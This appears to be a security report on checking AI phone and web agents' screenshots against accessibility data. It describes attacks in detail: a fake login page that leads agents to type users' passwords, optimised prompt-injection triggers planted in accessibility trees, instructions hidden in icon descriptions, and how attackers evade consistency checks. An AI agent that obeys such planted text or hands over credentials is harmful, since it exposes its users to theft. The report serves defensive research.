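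A screen reader announces an element by its text. If an element has no text, as with most icons, the app's developer has to supply a description. The researchers measured what share of visible pictures and controls without text had a description.

| Elements that need a description | Share with one, Rico | Share with one, AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
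| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, are the least likely to have descriptions. Counting the hints that some apps show in empty fields raises the share that have one in AndroidControl to only 30.99 per cent.

AndroidControl covers fewer apps, which were chosen for task demonstrations and are probably better maintained, so the difference between the collections does not show that apps improved by 40 points in seven years. The figures somewhat understate coverage, because some of the pictures are decorative and need no description.

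Screens in AndroidControl average 12 or 13 undescribed elements. A program that stopped the agent whenever it found one would probably stop it on most screens.

Missing descriptions are less of a problem for detecting hidden text. A button labelled "Book" needs no description because that word normally appears in the accessibility data. An arrow without a description contains no words, so text recognition finds nothing to compare with the accessibility data. Missing descriptions do cause trouble when a picture contains words, as many adverts do, or when the program has to confirm what a wordless button does.

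### Checking positions when descriptions are missing

An element without a description still appears in the accessibility tree, along with its type, the rectangle it occupies and whether it responds to a tap. Suppose an agent decides to send a message by pressing a paper-aeroplane icon that the developer has not described. The program can confirm that the chat app has a button at that point, but not that the button sends the message.

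AndroidControl gives some idea of how well this would work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each recorded tap with the accessibility data and found an element at the tap's position in 99.92 per cent of cases. Such a match is easy to get, because a window's background can count as an element and fill the whole screen.

A stricter program would require the tap to land on an element marked as tappable, or inside one. In AndroidControl, 18.42 per cent of the matched taps would have failed this test, even though people made them during ordinary tasks. Recordings averaged 3.4 taps each. If failures were independent, a task with three taps would have about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A more lenient program could ignore the tappable mark and look for an element of roughly the expected size and shape.

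Position checks don't work in apps that draw their own interface. A game may appear in the accessibility data as one large rectangle with no buttons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also exclude web views, which display web pages inside apps, from their count because they treat a web view's contents as hidden from the accessibility tree. The program could skip the comparison for such apps, but a malicious app could then avoid the check by drawing its own interface.

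### Elements behind a dialog

The accessibility data can also include things the user cannot see. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) studies desktop agents that receive the accessibility tree as a flat list of elements. When a dialog opens, its buttons are listed alongside those of the window behind it, with nothing to show which are on top. Visually hidden elements also stay in the list.

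In one example, a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page. An agent working from the list tried to use the page behind the dialog and failed. An agent working from screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places.

The same loss of order could make a consistency check give the wrong result. If a dialog's "Accept" button covers a shop's "Cancel" button, and the program accepts any element with the right name at the right position, it could approve a tap that is meant for "Cancel" but lands on "Accept".

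Takeshita and colleagues restore some of the order by looking for elements that have newly appeared and for words such as "cookie" or "accept". This is reasonable for getting an agent past ordinary dialogs, but an attacker can choose different words. The full method, which also shortens and reorganises the list, raised the success rate on 358 desktop tasks from 15.6 per cent with the original list to 20.7 per cent. Dialog detection alone lowered it to 13.4 per cent.

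Android may have less of this problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified the top element under each tap using the stack of visible windows and the order in which Android drew elements. Both were in AndroidControl's records, so a developer who wants to compare sources should keep them when turning the tree into text.

### When one app supplies both sources

Even complete accessibility data doesn't help if the attacker wrote it. If an app puts the same false information in its window and in that window's accessibility data, the two match and the comparison doesn't detect the deception.

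Zhang and colleagues' fake login page is an example of this. The malicious app runs an accessibility service that notifies it when WeChat opens, then displays a copy of WeChat's login page in its own window. The agent sees the password request and enters the password the user has already given it. The malicious app can then close the page, leaving the real WeChat on the screen.

The agent tried to enter the credentials in all 20 trials with each of the five frameworks, or 100 out of 100. All the trials used a copy of one app's page, so they say little about how well a cruder copy would work. If the fake page used standard Android components, a consistency check would give this result:

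| | Real login page | Fake login page |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the picture | "Password", "Log in" | "Password", "Log in" |
| Words in the accessibility data | "Password", "Log in" | "Password", "Log in" |
| Result of the comparison | Match | Match |
| App that owns the window | WeChat | The malicious app |

Only the last row differs, so the program has to check which app owns the window. It should get the owner's name from Android's own records, since the malicious app can write "WeChat" anywhere in its window.

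Checking the app's identity also has drawbacks. Many apps let people sign in through a browser or another company's app, so a strict rule would block some genuine logins. When a page opens in a browser, the browser owns the window whether the page is genuine or fake, so the program has to check the site's address instead.

### Instructions planted in the accessibility data

An attacker can also use the accessibility data to give the agent instructions. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attack on a web agent built with the Browser Gym framework and the model Llama-3.1-8B. The framework turns each page into an accessibility tree and passes it to the model as text. The researchers added a short string, called a trigger, that software had adjusted until the model gave the response they wanted.

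For each site, the software looked for one trigger *t* that would work with many different requests. It tried to minimise

−Σ log P(*y* | *b*ᵢ ‖ *t* ‖ *a*ᵢ)

Here *y* is the action the attacker wants, and *b*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the text before and after the trigger for request *i*. P is the probability that the model responds with *y*, and ‖ again joins the pieces. The sum covered 25 requests, and the researchers then tested each trigger on 200.

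The researchers tested the attack on five real websites by inserting the triggers into text prepared from the pages, without changing the live sites. The lowest success rate was 83 per cent, on a tour company's site where the aim was to make the agent click a banner advert. The attack failed more often when a request had one obvious correct action.

In another test, the researchers aimed to steal login details. They prepared a single trigger using eight login pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent gave away the username or password on six of the eleven, and both on three.

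Because P depends on the model, a trigger may not work on a different one. The researchers tried their site triggers on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B without success. The model they attacked is also small by current standards, so the 83 per cent figure should not be taken as the rate for current products.

A comparison with the screenshot would catch some of these triggers, such as text hidden with a transparent font, which appears in the tree but not in the screenshot. The comparison is less useful for a trigger in a link's address, which the page normally does not display, or for an instruction that an app could put in an icon's description.

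The program cannot treat every unmatched description as an attack, because each AndroidControl screen has about 17 elements that have a description but show no text of their own. It could flag unusually long descriptions or ones addressed to an AI system, but that would rely on a guess about what an attack looks like.

A simpler precaution for agents that work from screenshots is to have the control program compare the accessibility data with the screen without passing the text to the model. Li and colleagues point out that attacks confined to accessibility data do not affect agents that see only the picture. If ordinary code makes the comparison, a planted instruction is only a string that fails to match, but a language model making the comparison could follow the instruction.

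### Android's restriction on accessibility services

Some agents may lose access to accessibility data altogether. Android's Advanced Protection is an optional setting that turns on strict security features, mainly for people at higher risk of attack. On Android 17, it lets only verified accessibility tools use the accessibility service, according to Google's *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 1 October 2026).

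Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes the restriction in an earlier test version. Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* calls that version "Android 17.2", which seems to be a mistake for Beta 2.

Google has good reason for this restriction. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) describes malware that uses accessibility services to record typing, draw fake login screens and transfer money from banking apps. Two of the seven attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, showing a fake login page and reading typed text, need an accessibility service, so the restriction should stop both in the form they tested.

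Android's Advanced Protection would also stop an agent that runs as an ordinary app and uses the accessibility service. Google counts screen readers and programs for switch, voice or Braille input as accessibility tools, but not automation tools or assistants, according to The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026). When the user turns Advanced Protection on, Android also revokes the accessibility permission from apps that already have it but don't count as accessibility tools. An agent that depends on accessibility data could then no longer read or operate other apps, and one that uses screenshots would lose the data it could check them against.

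Host-driven agents may be less affected. Their control program can request a description of the screen through ADB's own tools without installing an accessibility service, so the restriction should not apply to it. Agents that rely on a helper app with accessibility access would be restricted like any other app. There appears to be no published test of the common agent frameworks with Advanced Protection turned on.

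Since December 2026, users have been able to pause Advanced Protection for three hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*). Someone could use the pause to run an agent, but malware already on the phone might be able to use it too. A permission that lets particular agents read the screen but not operate it would be safer than asking users to switch off their protection.

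Even when an agent keeps its access to accessibility data, an app can withhold the contents of fields it has marked as sensitive. These may well be the password and payment fields, where a second source to check the screen against would be most useful.

### What an attacker loses when two sources must agree

People who favour the comparison can accept all this and still argue that an attacker who has to keep two sources consistent has fewer options than one who only has to change a picture. Some attackers, such as an app that alters a saved screenshot, cannot change the railway app's accessibility data at all.

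The table shows which attacks this should rule out. It is based on how the attacks work, not on tests.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Should the comparison expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to a saved screenshot | Picture only | Yes, unless the text is inside an image such as an advert |
| Pictures of two buttons swapped in a screenshot | Picture only | Yes, if the data names the buttons |
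| Faint text in another app's overlay | Picture and the overlay's own data | Usually, if the program keeps each window's data separate |
| Instruction in an icon's description | Both sources, in the attacker's own app | Not reliably |
| Fake login page | Both sources | No |
| Hostile message in a real chat app | The message in both sources | No |

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) offers some support for this argument from outside Android. It describes a program that allows an agent's action only if evidence from the page's code, text recognition and accessibility data supports it. None of 493 attempts to disguise content, for example with lookalike letters or invisible characters, got past the parser that reads this evidence. But an attacker who controlled the structure of the metadata could bypass it easily.

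The paper treats that stronger attacker as someone who has already compromised the infrastructure. On a phone, every app has a similar power, because it writes the accessibility data for its own window. The 493 failures are therefore encouraging when the attacker targets somebody else's app, but much less so when the attack comes from an app the agent has opened.

Requiring the screenshot and the accessibility data to agree does not always make an attack visible to the user either. If a malicious app draws a faint instruction in its own window with a standard text component, both sources contain the words. The program would need a separate rule against faint text to force the attacker to display the instruction visibly, and that helps only if the user is watching.

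### A test with ordinary apps and an adaptive attacker

Researchers could settle much of this question by measuring false alarms on AndroidControl, which already pairs screens with accessibility data, so they wouldn't need to run an agent. They would need to add games, maps and apps built around web pages, because a dataset collected for task demonstrations may include too few of them.

A test limited to the icons that people tap would make accessibility data look more complete than it is. In AndroidControl, 69.96 per cent of tapped icons had descriptions, against about 61 per cent of the other icons on the same screens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting agents' success separately for targets with and without descriptions, and it would be sensible to report false alarms the same way.

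The attack trials should compare four set-ups: no check, a check of the app's identity, a comparison of the screen with the accessibility data, and both checks together. Without the identity-only trials, the comparison might get credit for catching attacks that the identity check alone would catch.

Attackers in a test should know how the check works and be able to revise their attacks after each failure. One group could control an overlay, another an app that the agent opens, and another only a web page or message. *Hallucination as Exploit* shows why a fixed set of attacks is not enough. Its check of the page's code wrongly accepted a forged data origin in all 100 trials before a fix and in none afterwards. The fix stopped the attack it was written for, but a new attack might still get through.

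For web agents, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* already uses attacks that adapt to the defence. Some lead to a destination that is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. The paper also notes that some earlier studies counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the planted content, and others only when the attacker achieved the final aim. A phone test should record both outcomes, because a later check may stop the harm after a bad click. It should also try successful attacks on agents that the attacker did not practise on. In the web study, these attacks carried over to other agents, unlike the triggers that Johnson and colleagues tried on other models.

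The comparison would be worth the extra work if it stopped many attacks that the identity check missed and interrupted few ordinary tasks. If attackers regained most of their success rate by moving instructions into icon descriptions or their own windows, developers would do better to use the identity check without the comparison.
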